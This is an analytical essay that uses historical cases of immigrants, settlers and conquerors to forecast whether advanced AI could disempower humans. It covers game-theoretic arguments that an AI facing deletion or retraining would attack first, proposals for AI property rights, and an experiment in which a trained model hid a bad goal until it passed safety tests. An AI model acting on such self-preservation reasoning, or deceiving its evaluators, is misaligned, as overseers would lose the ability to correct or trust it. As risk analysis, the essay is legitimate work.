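The economist Robin Hanson thinks much of the fear of AI is prejudice. In his Quillette essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he points out that people have long engaged in "othering", marking out groups for suspicion and domination because they seem different. He adds that most people now say they disapprove of this, but that treating AI the same way is becoming respectable. His blog post *Defy Your Neck-Hairs* traces the fear to a general wariness of people unlike ourselves and argues that this instinct is misfiring. He thinks "hate" and "intolerance" are fair words for the result.

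Hanson also makes an economic argument about a rebellion in which AI systems only free themselves and leave other property alone. Because AI is easy to copy, competition would keep its wages close to the cost of running it, so humans would lose little by no longer owning it and could do well by owning other things. But most people own little apart from their ability to work, and Hanson accepts that a fairly sudden shift to an economy dominated by AI is likely enough to worry about.

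Robin Hanson sees AI systems as descendants as well as outsiders. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he argues that we must leave them free to adapt to their new worlds and choose what they become. Human values have changed a great deal over the centuries, and he expects our biological descendants' values to be very unlike ours too, so it would be inconsistent to fear strange values only in machines.

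Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, replies that it is reasonable to fear some differences. If Bob likes murdering people and is about to gain a lot of power, his neighbours are not bigots for trying to stop him. The dispute is therefore about whether AI will be dangerous, and Carlsmith finds Hanson's case thin. Hanson expects AI systems to resemble us because companies will design them to do jobs that people do now. He also expects them to behave because laws and social pressure will restrain them as they restrain us. Carlsmith objects that a system can fit into the economy without sharing human values, and that the law may not protect people once AI systems hold most of the hard power.

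Carlsmith takes the point about descendants more seriously. If future humans would come to value things that seem worthless to us, even after reflection, then consistency could equally mean trying to steer them too. He isn't comfortable with that, and thinks people who want to control the values of AI should feel some of the same discomfort. This matters a lot for ethics, but less for forecasting what happens to people now alive, who would probably rather have grandchildren whose values they find strange than lose their homes.

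AI systems may not act as a group, and this point, raised in a comment below Carlsmith's essay, matters more for the forecast. Clever people could in principle gang up on everyone else, but they don't think of themselves as a side, and a plotter risks exposure with each attempt to recruit someone. Another reader replied that the result might look much the same to us even if the AI systems never united. Immigrants rarely act as a bloc either, so their hosts' experience shows how incumbents fare when newcomers don't unite.

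Past fears of immigrants provide a rough test of Hanson's diagnosis. In 1751 Benjamin Franklin worried that German settlers in Pennsylvania would soon be numerous enough to "Germanize us". A century later, a large American political party campaigned against Irish and German Catholics, partly because it thought they would obey the Pope. Neither takeover happened, so these fears seem to have been mistaken, but two examples don't show how often such fears come true.

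### What studies of immigration have found

Most of the research covers rich countries over the past few decades. *The Economic and Fiscal Consequences of Immigration*, a 2016 review of the American evidence by a panel of the US National Academies, found that immigration had very little effect on the overall wages of native-born workers over ten years or more. The losses it did find fell mainly on earlier immigrants and, in some studies, on native-born workers who had not finished high school. Alessandro Caiumi and Giovanni Peri (2024) find that immigration between 2000 and 2019 raised the wages of less educated native-born workers by 1.7% to 2.6%.

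The effects of sudden arrivals are more contested, and sudden arrivals are the better match for AI. In 1980 about 125,000 Cubans left for Florida within a few months, and Miami's workforce grew by 7%. The economist David Card found no effect on local wages. George Borjas later looked only at men who had not finished high school and found a 10–30% drop in their wages, which other economists attribute to changes in who was surveyed. When Germany let Czech workers commute across the border in the early 1990s, Christian Dustmann and two colleagues found that local wages barely fell, but local employment fell by about 0.9% for each percentage point that the Czechs added to the workforce. Firms mostly kept the locals they had and hired fewer new ones.

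Many of these studies assume that technology stays the same when workers arrive. *Michael Clemens on Immigration and Innovation* (Esche, 2026) introduces a lecture by Clemens, an economist, on what changes without that assumption. Immigrants in the United States start companies and obtain patents at higher rates than the native-born, so their largest effect may be on which products and jobs exist. The same could be true of AI, which may produce far more inventions than any group of migrants. A country could become much richer this way while many of its workers became poorer, so average income would be a bad guide to how people were faring.

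Estimates of how immigrants affect public finances depend on which spending is attributed to them. The National Academies panel estimated that first-generation immigrants and their dependants cost American governments $279 billion more than they paid in 2013, if each person is assigned an equal share of all spending, including defence. Counting only the extra spending that immigrants caused cuts the figure to $43 billion, since defence spending would be about the same without them. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2024 that the recent surge in immigration would reduce federal deficits by $0.9 trillion over eleven years. In 2025 it estimated that the surge had cost state and local governments a net $9.2 billion in 2023. Denmark's finance ministry found that immigrants from Western countries and their descendants added a net 7 billion kroner to the budget in 2018, while those from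 other countries cost it 31 billion, or about 1.4% of national income.

Prison records suggest that immigrants to the United States commit fewer crimes than people born there. Ran Abramitzky, Leah Boustan and colleagues found that immigrants have not had a higher incarceration rate than the US-born at any time since 1870, and are now about 60% less likely to be in prison. In Sweden, by contrast, the national crime prevention council reported in 2021 that immigrants were 2.5 times as likely to be registered by police as suspects as people born in Sweden to two Swedish-born parents. The ratio was below two after adjustment for age, sex, income and similar factors.

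Immigrants and their children often become more like the host population, but not reliably. In *Streets of Gold* (2022), Abramitzky and Boustan report that, in records going back to the nineteenth century, the children of poor immigrants from nearly every country climbed higher than the children of equally poor Americans. Much of the early advantage came from settling in places with better prospects. Immigrants also gave their children less foreign-sounding names the longer they stayed, closing about half the naming gap with native-born parents within twenty years. The National Academies panel found that second-generation adults each contribute about $1,700 a year more to state and local budgets than they cost, compared with $1,300 for adults whose families have been in the country longer. In Sweden, however, people born there to two immigrant parents were slightly over three times as likely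 as the comparison group to become crime suspects, a higher ratio than for immigrants themselves.

Even the worst of these figures is small compared with the losses in earlier classes. A government deficit of 1.4% of national income is a serious political problem, but far less serious than losing a country. If AI fully belongs in this class, people have little to fear beyond lost jobs and some social friction.

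### Newcomers who arrive weaker

The main objection to using this class is that most immigrants arrive with less power than their hosts. They often speak the language badly, own little, can't vote at first, and live under laws that other people wrote. The host country controls the police and the army, and it can usually deport immigrants. The studies of wages and crime show that hosts do well while they stay in charge, which few people doubted. They contain almost no cases where the newcomers became stronger than the incumbents, which is the case that matters for AI.

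Immigration and AI also differ in scale. Even in 2023, when immigration was exceptionally high, net arrivals added only about 1% to the US population. Companies could start millions of copies of an AI model within days if they had enough chips.

The tendency of later generations to grow more like their hosts may not carry over to AI either. Immigrants' children become like their neighbours by going to school with them, befriending them and often marrying them. The closest equivalent for AI is training on text, nearly all of which came from people. Barnett expects this training to give AI systems largely human social and moral concepts, and he thought GPT-4, a model from 2023, was already more ethical than a large fraction of humans. This is a real reason for optimism about such systems, but a person can understand a moral concept without caring about it, and GPT-4 had no power to misuse.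 Companies also choose how to train each new model, so later models won't necessarily grow more like us the way later generations of an immigrant family usually grow more like their hosts.

This objection doesn't rule out the class for the period when AI systems are still weaker than people and subject to their laws. Barnett's forecast could be right for that period. Forecasting what might happen afterwards requires cases of immigrants who became powerful.

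### Rich minorities

Some immigrant groups have become much richer than their hosts. Ethnic Chinese people make up around 3% of Indonesia's population. Amy Chua's *World on Fire* (2003) cites an estimate that they controlled about 70% of the country's private economy in the 1990s, though other scholars think that figure is far too high. South Asians, many of whose families had arrived under British rule, dominated Uganda's commerce when it became independent in 1962.

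In Uganda and Indonesia, the rich newcomers were the victims. Idi Amin gave Uganda's Asians ninety days to leave in 1972, and more than 50,000 went, mostly without their property. Rioters in Jakarta burned Chinese shops and raped Chinese women in May 1998. Medieval England treated its Jews similarly. They had come after the Norman Conquest and lent money under the king's protection. Edward I expelled them in 1290, after decades of heavy taxes had left them with little for the Crown to take.

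These cases count against the view that wealth alone brings control. None of these groups commanded an army or had many supporters among the poor. In Fiji, where descendants of Indian labourers made up about half the population, a government that relied on their votes took office in April 1987. The army, which was almost entirely indigenous Fijian, overthrew it a month later.

The cases suggest that people could keep control for some time after AI systems came to dominate the economy, as long as people still ran the police and the army and could do without the AI systems' help. Uganda managed without its Asian merchants, though its economy collapsed. A country whose power stations, hospitals and weapons all depended on AI would find it much harder to expel the AI systems. Carlsmith has this situation in mind when he doubts that the law would still protect people.

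Americans in Hawaii became rich and also took power. In the mid-1800s the Hawaiian kingdom gave foreigners the right to own land and appointed some of them as judges and ministers. In 1887 an armed militia of mostly white residents forced the king to sign a constitution that took away most of his power and many of his subjects' votes. Six years later a committee of businessmen and lawyers overthrew the queen while American marines and sailors stood nearby. American citizens were then only about 2% of the population, though imported diseases had by then killed most Native Hawaiians. Sanford Dole, who became president of the new republic, was born in Honolulu to American missionaries and had sat on the kingdom's supreme court. This takeover began roughly by Barnett's route for AI, through legal rights, jobs and property.

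### Mexican Texas

When Mexico became independent in 1821, its province of Texas had at most about 4,000 Mexican inhabitants, known as Tejanos, and Comanches and other Native peoples controlled much of the land. The government wanted settlers to help hold the frontier, so it let Stephen Austin, an American, bring in 300 families, who received land almost for free in return for becoming Catholics and loyal Mexican citizens. In 1825 his colony had about 1,800 people, of whom 443 were slaves.

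At first, the settlers behaved much as Barnett expects AI systems to behave. When other Americans near the border declared a republic in 1826, Austin's militia marched with Mexican troops to put them down. A forecaster writing in 1827 could reasonably have called Mexico's immigration policy in Texas a success.

Mexico sent General Manuel de Mier y Terán to inspect Texas in 1828. He wrote that Mexican influence shrank as he travelled east, until it was almost nothing in Nacogdoches, where foreigners outnumbered Mexicans by about ten to one. The Americans there ran their own schools, and he warned that Texas could throw the whole country into revolution. Mexico banned further immigration from the United States in 1830 but had too few soldiers to enforce the ban. Thousands more Americans came, and the government lifted the ban in 1834.

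In 1836 an American agent, Henry Morfit, estimated that Texas had 30,000 Anglo-Americans, 5,000 slaves, 14,200 Native people and fewer than 3,500 Mexicans. The settlers had begun an armed revolt the previous autumn, after President Santa Anna began replacing the federal constitution with central rule. They also wanted to protect slavery, which Mexico had tried to abolish. They declared independence in March 1836 and captured Santa Anna in April. The United States annexed Texas in 1845, and by the end of the war that followed, Mexico had lost about half its territory.

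No individual settler could have defeated Mexico, so an argument like Barnett's, which doubts that a single AI could take over the world, would have given Mexico little reason to feel safe. The settlers won because there were so many of them, the Mexican state was weak and far away, and volunteers and money came from a powerful neighbour. This foreign support fits Harari's worry about AI systems that are loyal to a foreign company or government.

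The revolt was not simply newcomers against incumbents. Other parts of Mexico also resisted Santa Anna, and three of the 59 men who signed the Texan declaration of independence were Mexicans. Juan Seguín, a Tejano who fought for Texas, later became mayor of San Antonio, but hostile Anglo-Americans drove him out in 1842. Many other Tejanos lost their land. They belong in the category of loss of rule or property, as does Mexico's government, although most Mexicans lived far to the south and saw little change until the war. Being immigrants did not protect the Cherokees, who had moved into Texas around 1820, at about the same time as the Anglo-Americans, and asked Mexico for land. The new republic's army expelled them in 1839.

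People now tend to describe the Anglo-Americans who settled in Texas as colonisers and the Germans who settled in Brazil and Russia as immigrants, largely because they know what happened later. In their early years, all three groups were foreigners whom a government had invited to settle a thinly populated frontier. Mexican law called the Anglo-Americans colonists, but in the nineteenth century that word covered many people who never took over anything. Russia invited Germans to farm along the Volga in the 1760s, and Brazil began settling German colonists in its far south in 1824. Both groups kept their own language for generations, and neither seized the country that had admitted it. Stalin deported the Volga Germans in 1941.

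Moving a group to the list of colonisers whenever it takes power distorts the base rate, because by definition no immigrants have then ever taken over a country. This is selection on the outcome again, but here it makes the newcomers look harmless. A fairer rule would sort groups by how they entered, and count as immigrants all those who came with the host government's permission and under its laws. The class would then include the newcomers to Texas and Hawaii, along with thousands of groups that did not take over, so the share of takeovers would be very low but not zero.

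AI systems also meet the fairer rule, since companies mostly introduce them legally and governments are free to regulate them. But the low rate comes mostly from groups that stayed weak. Anyone who expects AI to become stronger than people should give more weight to the few groups that outgrew their hosts' ability to enforce the law. There are too few of those for a reliable rate, so Terán's method may be more useful. He looked at how many settlers there were, who ran the schools, and how much influence Mexico still had in each town, rather than relying on what the settlers said about their loyalty. He saw the danger eight years before Mexico lost the province.

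## What separated the incumbents who kept their position from those who lost it

A forecaster can judge all the earlier cases by their features, as General Terán judged Texas, rather than by what historians call the newcomers. The table uses six features that writers on war, trade and AI think matter. It splits some classes because their members fared so differently. The entries are rough judgements, and a specialist in any one case would probably change a few.

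| Incumbents | Power gap | Newcomers' need for their labour or trade | Divisions among incumbents | Shared norms or kinship | Institutions that made promises binding | Growth in newcomers' numbers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large animals that met humans | Very large | None, except as food | Could not unite | None | None | Slow | Extinction or mass death |
| Island animals that met predators | Large | None, except as food | Could not unite | None | None | Fast | Extinction for some |
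| Colonised peoples: Tasmania | Very large | Little | No common authority | Few | None | Fast | Mass death |
| Colonised peoples: Mexico and Peru | Large, though disputed | High | Deep | Few | Weak | Slow | Mass death |
| Colonised peoples: India | Small, then large | High | Deep | Few | Weak | Slow | Loss of rule |
| Countries under a conquering elite | Small | High | Some to deep | Some, growing in England | Weak | Slow | Loss of rule, with mass death in places |
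| Rulers overthrown by slave soldiers | Small | Low for the ruler, high for his subjects | Heir against officers | Same religion | Weak | Slow | Loss of rule |
| Hosts of most modern immigrants | Hosts stronger | High | Varied | Usually growing | Strong | Slow | Coexistence |
| Hosts in Mexican Texas | Hosts stronger, then weaker | Little | Deep | Some | Weak | Fast | Loss of rule or property |

Incumbents who stayed stronger than the newcomers mostly kept control, as the hosts of most immigrants have. Where incumbents lost control, whether ordinary people survived seems to have depended more on whether the newcomers had a use for them than on the power gap. The British wanted taxes and soldiers from India but only land from Tasmania. Mexico and Peru are the exception, since the Spanish relied on native labour and most of the people died anyway, largely from disease.

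It is hard to conclude much more than that from nine rows, partly because the features tend to occur together. Institutions that bound both sides appear only where the hosts were stronger, so it is hard to tell whether the institutions or the strength protected anyone. Separating the two effects requires some theory about how each feature works.

### Why a growing newcomer can't make a convincing promise

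War destroys things, so two rational sides should be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. Suppose each has an even chance of winning everything, and a war would destroy a tenth of it. Each side would get 45% on average by fighting, so an equal split is better for both. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argues that essentially two things can stop rational sides from reaching such a deal. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and reasons to lie about it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep the bargain.

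The problem of trust is worst when one side is growing stronger. Fearon models two sides that repeatedly divide something valuable. Suppose it yields one unit a year forever, and both sides value a unit next year at 0.9 of a unit now, so owning all of it permanently is worth 10 units. The newcomer has a 30% chance of winning a war this year and an 80% chance from next year on. Fighting a war reduces each side's payoff by 1 unit.

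1. If the incumbent fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6.
2. If it waits, the best it can hope for this year is the whole unit. From next year the newcomer can demand 0.9 of every unit, because the incumbent would do no better by fighting. The remaining 0.1 a year is worth 0.9 today, so waiting is worth at most 1.9.
3. The incumbent therefore attacks at once.

Both sides would have preferred a permanent split of 65 to 35 rather than war, since the incumbent would get 6.5 instead of the 6 it can expect from fighting, and the newcomer 3.5 instead of 2. But nobody could stop the newcomer from demanding more next year. In general, the incumbent attacks when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the newcomer's chances of winning now and later, δ is the value of next year's unit relative to this year's, and c is the value a war destroys for the incumbent.

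Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked later. Nobody in this model is lying or bent on conquest, so people might have reason to strike early even against an AI whose goals were modest and well understood, and the AI would have reason to expect them to.

Incumbents have attacked early less often than the model predicts. Mexico first responded to the danger in Texas by banning immigration rather than attacking, though Sultan Turanshah did move against his father's Mamluks. Fearon's main example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of Russian power. He doubts that this fear alone would have caused the war, though it made them more willing to risk one.

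A rising side can sometimes reassure its rival by giving up part of its new strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some as well. But concessions by the weaker side can make matters worse if they give the stronger side more power. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few tiny islands, largely because he could have used them to press for more. Giving AI systems control of a power grid or a chip factory would be a concession of that kind. It might seem small, but it would make the next demand harder to refuse.

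### When settlers traded and when they raided

Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, try to explain why settlers and Native Americans, over centuries of dealings, sometimes made treaties and sometimes went to war. According to The American Conservative's summary of their model, the choice depended on the losses and effort involved in fighting compared with negotiating. Better weapons on one side made fighting easier and therefore more likely. Negotiating was easier when a tribe had clear rights to its land that other tribes recognised.

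Anderson and McChesney's evidence is a count of treaties and battles. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840, but battles outnumbered treaties over the next thirty years. They connect the change to the standing army that came out of the Mexican War of the 1840s. Before then, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia, so they had good reason to negotiate. Afterwards, soldiers did the fighting and taxpayers paid for it. Christianity Today's *Don’t Circle the Wagons* (2007) adds that war benefited the careers and budgets of the army's full-time officers.

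The timing fits this explanation only roughly. A summary from the International Center for Law & Economics, also titled *Raid or Trade?*, says battles were rare until about 1830, which suggests relations may have begun to worsen before the army grew. The settler population was also growing quickly and moving into new regions, so the army's growth was not the only change.

A treaty is also weak evidence of fair dealing. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, concluded from the terms of the treaties that the government used its military strength to push down the price of land. *Settler colonialism coercion and activism* (2020) argues that relations were coercive even when they stopped short of war. The United States removed the Cherokees under an 1835 treaty that a small faction had signed without the authority of the Cherokee government. A count like this one would record that agreement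 as a treaty rather than a battle, although thousands of Cherokees died in camps or on the way west.

The early decades therefore show that settlers usually negotiated when they stood to lose a lot by fighting. But most tribes eventually lost their land whether settlers bought it or took it by force, so this period doesn't show that selling helped tribes keep their position. On the four-outcome scale, trade seems to have done more to prevent deaths than loss of property.

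### Why people don't trade with ants

Grace (2023) argues in *We don't trade with ants* that ants could do useful work for us, and that we don't hire them because nobody can tell them what the job is. Her essay answers people who doubt that AI will trade with us and point out that we don't trade with ants. She thinks they are mostly wrong to assume that ants have nothing we want, or that we could simply take it if they did. She guesses that a colony could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. Ants would have an even bigger advantage inside pipes.

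In the human cases, communication alone gave the weaker side little protection. Spanish conquerors and American slave owners could talk to the people whose land or labour they took. AI systems can already talk to us, an important difference that the comparison with ants leaves out. Communication makes a bargain possible, but the stronger side will bargain only if it expects to lose less that way than by using force.

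Grace's ants can also get into pipes that are too small for people. Humans may have no comparable advantage over AI systems with good robots.

### A game in which both sides strike first

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, think people could make bargaining the better choice by changing the law. Their paper, *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), considers AI systems that can plan, have somewhat different goals from their owners, and could plausibly win or lose a fight with humanity. Under current law, such a system is property. Its owner would usually gain by deleting or retraining it, and the police and the army would back the owner if it resisted. The system can permanently prevent this only by disempowering everyone who might help the owner.

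They give the two sides these payoffs, where a higher number is better and "ignore" means leaving the other side alone:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The AI and humans are in a prisoner's dilemma. If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI does better by attacking either way, and so do humans, so both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if both had held back.

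The company that owns the AI is in much the same position as a settler backed by an army. It keeps the gains from replacing a disobedient system, while other people bear most of the risk of retaliation.

Threats of punishment would not help, because the AI already expects to be deleted. Salib and Goldstein also consider giving AI systems a right not to be deleted, while still letting owners put them to work. If that right raises the AI's payoff for obeying from 0 to 1,500 and lowers the human payoff from 5,000 to 3,500, the AI does better by obeying. But this solution is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 to humans instead of 5,000, they would have to give up more than 1,000 to keep the AI obedient, leaving them with less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring it. An AI would also have reason to doubt that people would honour a right that left them so much worse off.

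Their proposal is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. A contract not to attack would be worthless, since no court would be left to enforce it after an attack. But courts could enforce small contracts. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could punish either side for cheating. In the model, each such exchange gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 exchanges, each has earned 5,001, which is more than it could have gained by attacking, and the exchanges can continue indefinitely.

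This result depends on both sides being very patient. The calculation counts a distant gain as much as one today. Discounting later gains would generally mean that more exchanges were needed, as Salib and Goldstein say, but if the discount is steep enough, no number of exchanges is enough. If each exchange is worth a fraction δ of the one before, the total can never exceed 3/(1 − δ), which is above 5,000 only if δ is greater than 0.9994. Both sides would have to discount the future by less than about 20% a year if they made one exchange a day, and by less than 0.06% a year if they made one exchange a year. An AI that expected to outgrow its need for people within a few years would discount future trade heavily.

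Even patient players might fight. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. He notes that repeating the game can't help them, because whoever is killed can't play again. Salib and Goldstein avoid this problem by making a partner worth more alive than dead. But they accept that a side that expects an attack still does best to attack first, and they hope that granting rights would signal peaceful intentions. Fearon thinks that two sides in this position should usually be able to resolve it by talking.

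There is some evidence that trade reduces violence. Salib and Goldstein cite a finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Most of this evidence comes from people who live under a common government or from states that could do each other serious harm. Germany and Russia went to war in 1914 even though Germany was Russia's largest trading partner.

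### When people have nothing left to sell

A more serious objection is that trade protects only those who still have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein reply with the theory of comparative advantage. Suppose a tax lawyer, Alice, earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant, Betty, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice should hire Betty, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. An AI could hire people for the same reason, even if it did every job better than they did.

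Whether an AI would hire people depends on what it is short of. If it is short of computer chips, it could hire people to maintain its servers and save the chips for more valuable work, since human labor doesn't use chips. If it is short of energy, it competes with people for something they need to stay alive. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then do better to seize the power supply and let people starve.

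Comparative advantage also shows only that trading with a weaker party can be better than leaving it alone. Taking its property may be better still. The game understates the payoff from attacking, because an attacker wins 5,000 once and then earns nothing, while traders keep earning forever. A real victor would keep producing. If an AI could earn 3 a round by itself after winning, the total from trading would never catch up with the total from attacking.

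Working horses show what can happen to a group whose labour loses its value. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and trucks replaced most of them. Their owners bred fewer and sent many to slaughter. Unlike horses, people can have children without an owner's permission, but they still need land, food and energy, which an AI might use for something else.

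Guive argues in *The case for AI property rights* that people could remain safe even with nothing to sell. The other American states could easily seize Alaska's roughly $1 trillion in wealth, but doing so would make everyone's property less secure. AI systems that relied on property rights in their dealings with each other would have the same reason to leave human property alone. Guive accepts that the argument fails if a single AI becomes dominant, if AI systems cooperate so well that they no longer need property rights, or if they can agree on rules that protect only AI systems.

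Rules that protect only the newcomers have worked before. American settlers took land from Native Americans for generations while keeping their own property fairly secure. Guive thinks that removing the Cherokees hurt Americans because it made other tribes less willing to trust their offers. That is plausible, but the removal did not make white farmers' own land much less safe. Uganda's expulsion of its Asian merchants fits Guive's argument better, since the economy collapsed, but the risk of economic harm did not stop Idi Amin from expelling them.

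Rights could also strengthen a dangerous newcomer. Americans in Texas and Hawaii acquired land legally and later helped to overthrow the governments that had allowed this. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AI systems any right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private. They argue that granting other rights would still reduce the danger on balance, because a moderately powerful AI without those rights would attack anyway. That argument depends on the assumption in their first game that such an AI would attack. If people could keep such systems under control for decades without giving them property rights, granting those rights would weaken the human position for little benefit.

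### What is known about AI at the end of 2026

Some columns of the table are fairly easy to fill in for AI. AI systems still need people to make their chips, run the power stations and repair the data centres. No existing institution could bind both sides, because the law treats AI systems as property, with no rights or duties. They can multiply faster than any earlier newcomer, limited mainly by the supply of chips.

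The incumbents are also divided. Companies and governments are competing to build the most capable AI systems, and *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* uses Fearon's argument to warn that a state might attack a rival that was close to building superintelligence. That war would be between humans, but similar divisions among incumbents helped Cortés and the East India Company.

Nobody knows how the power gap between people and AI systems will change, or how quickly. People can still switch off and replace the systems they run, although the best of these already surpass humans at many kinds of intellectual work. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, an interview with Daniel Filan, Salib gives GPT-4 as an example of a system too weak to threaten anyone. Systems at the end of 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4, so that example offers little reassurance about them.

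It is also unclear how long AI will need human labour, whether training on human writing gives it human norms or only the ability to imitate them, and whether AI systems from rival companies would unite. Guive doubts that they would unite perfectly, because they too would have private information and trouble making binding promises. But copies of a single model might unite much more easily.

On the known features, AI looks most like the American settlers in Texas around 1827. In both cases, the incumbents are stronger but divided, institutions are weak, and the newcomers can multiply quickly. The main difference is that AI systems still depend heavily on people, while the settlers could feed and arm themselves.

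### Newcomers whom the incumbents make

With AI, the incumbents build and train the newcomers, which has no close precedent in the table. The Aztecs could not shape what the Spanish wanted. Al-Salih came closest with his Mamluks, but they arrived with human desires that he had not designed. AI companies can choose much more, including what a system learns from and which behaviour they reward.

This kind of control has worked on domesticated animals. From 1959, Soviet geneticists selectively bred silver foxes for tameness. By the tenth generation about 18% of the pups eagerly sought human contact, and by the twentieth about 35% did. Some also developed floppy ears and patchy coats, which nobody had selected for. Training an AI to behave in one way might likewise change it in ways its makers did not intend, and some of those changes might be harder to notice than physical ones.

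The foxes also didn't know what the breeders were testing, whereas an AI may know and behave well only during the test. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model to have a bad goal, and the model reasoned that it should hide the goal until it had passed its safety tests. Because the researchers gave the model that goal deliberately, the experiment shows that such deception is possible but is little evidence of how often it would arise by accident. Still, the possibility weakens the comparison with animals, whose breeders could mostly trust the behavior they saw.

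Companies have a commercial reason to make AI systems cooperative. Guive thinks giving these systems property rights would strengthen that reason, because a company could then recover its costs only from a system willing to share its wages. However, a system that willingly pays its maker might still treat everyone else badly.

Children are the more hopeful parallel, because they eventually become stronger than the people who raised them, yet each generation usually takes over from the last without violence. In the United States, there are well over a hundred million parents, and a few hundred are killed by their children each year. If parents and children were the right reference class, people would have very little to fear.

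But most parents have little power for their children to seize. Royal families may be a better comparison, and their record is worse. Selim I forced his father, the Ottoman sultan, off the throne in 1512, and the Mughal prince Aurangzeb imprisoned his father, Shah Jahan, in 1658. These famous cases can't show how often heirs did this, but they suggest that upbringing and kinship protect parents less when a throne is at stake.

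Children also inherit most of their nature from their parents, whereas AI companies have to work out how to train good character into a model. Adults get to know children over many years of dependence before handing anything over to them, but AI companies often replace a model within a year or so, which leaves little time to learn what it is like.

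## Rules philosophers have proposed for choosing a class

Parents and kings both raise their successors, but their records differ so much that a forecaster using either has to choose between them. Philosophers have sought a rule for such choices since the nineteenth century. The English logician John Venn, who published *The Logic of Chance* in 1866, pointed out that every person or event has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. In one of his invented examples, living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with consumption. Even if both figures were true, a doctor who knew them still wouldn't know whether to send John Smith, a consumptive Englishman, to Madeira.

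Venn thought that many of Smith's other properties probably affected his chances too. His reason for ignoring most of them, which he called practical, was that statistics deals in averages of large numbers and few people share all of Smith's properties. The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach, whose *The Theory of Probability* appeared in English in 1949, later named the problem and proposed the best-known rule for solving it.

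### Why a different account of probability doesn't help

Reichenbach was a frequentist, meaning he took a probability to be how often something happens in a class. In 2007 Alan Hájek argued that versions of every other major account of probability also have the reference class problem.

The classical account, which goes back to Laplace, divides the number of favourable possibilities by the number of equally possible ones, so the answer depends on how one lists the possibilities. Treating the four outcomes on the outcome scale as equally possible gives a 25% chance of human extinction, while listing only extinction and survival gives 50%. On the logical account, a probability measures how strongly evidence supports a conclusion, so it changes with the evidence one includes. On the propensity account, it measures the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result. Salmon (1971), in *Statistical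 Explanation*, notes that the difficulty then is how to describe the set-up. AI that arrives during an arms race may have a different tendency from AI that arrives under a treaty, and the actual arrival will fit many such descriptions.

Subjectivists take a probability to be a person's degree of belief. The most permissive ask only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another, so one forecaster can give human extinction 1%, another can give it 90%, and neither has made a mistake. This avoids the reference class problem, but Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories because they leave unclear why anyone should use probabilities to decide what to do. Stricter subjectivists want beliefs to match known frequencies, so they have to say which frequencies. Similarly, Devanesan (2023) argues in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* that calling a patient's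 probability a degree of belief doesn't help much, because the doctor still has to decide which objective considerations should determine it.

Hájek thinks that asking for the probability of an event is an incomplete question, because a probability always holds relative to some condition. Textbooks usually start from unconditional probabilities and use them to define conditional ones, as P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B). Hájek proposes starting from conditional probabilities instead. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads if someone tosses it, even if there is no definite probability that anyone will. Similarly, a species' chance of extinction might be 50% given that it is a large animal that met humans, and under 1% given that it is an island bird that met one new kind of predator. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they have different conditions.

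Hájek concedes that his proposal leaves open a second question, which is which of these conditional probabilities a person should act on. A minister deciding how much to spend on AI safety can't act on both 50% and 1%. There is no historical frequency for the natural choice, the probability given everything known about AI, because no past newcomer fits that whole description.

### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

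Reichenbach's rule was to use "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". This works fairly well for a life insurer, which can usually find enough men of the same age with the same illness to estimate a sick man's chances of survival.

Salmon points out that the two halves of the rule conflict, because narrowing a class usually leaves fewer cases and so makes its statistics less reliable. Reichenbach knew this and left the balance to practical judgement. He also held that a probability for a single event is only a convenient fiction, taken from the class to which someone has assigned the event.

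The conflict is severe for AI. Adding conditions one at a time gives classes that resemble it more and more closely:

| Conditions on the newcomer | Cases that remain |
|---|---|
| Settled among incumbents | More than 37,000 introduced species, as well as many human groups |
| Also more capable than the incumbents | Humans among large animals, European empires in up to 111 countries, and some others |
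| Also made or trained by the incumbents | A handful of slave-soldier regimes, if training counts as making and military strength as capability |
| Also non-biological | None |

As the class narrows, the statistics become unreliable well before there are no cases left. European powers colonised 92 of the 111 countries in the sample described earlier. If those cases were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 75% to 89%. Slave soldiers founded their own ruling line in two of the five well-known regimes, which gives an interval of about 5% to 85%. The real uncertainty is larger in both rows, because there were so few colonisers and because the five regimes are famous ones. Someone following Reichenbach would therefore probably return to the second row and drop the condition that incumbents made the newcomer, even though that may be the most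 important difference between AI and the conquistadors.

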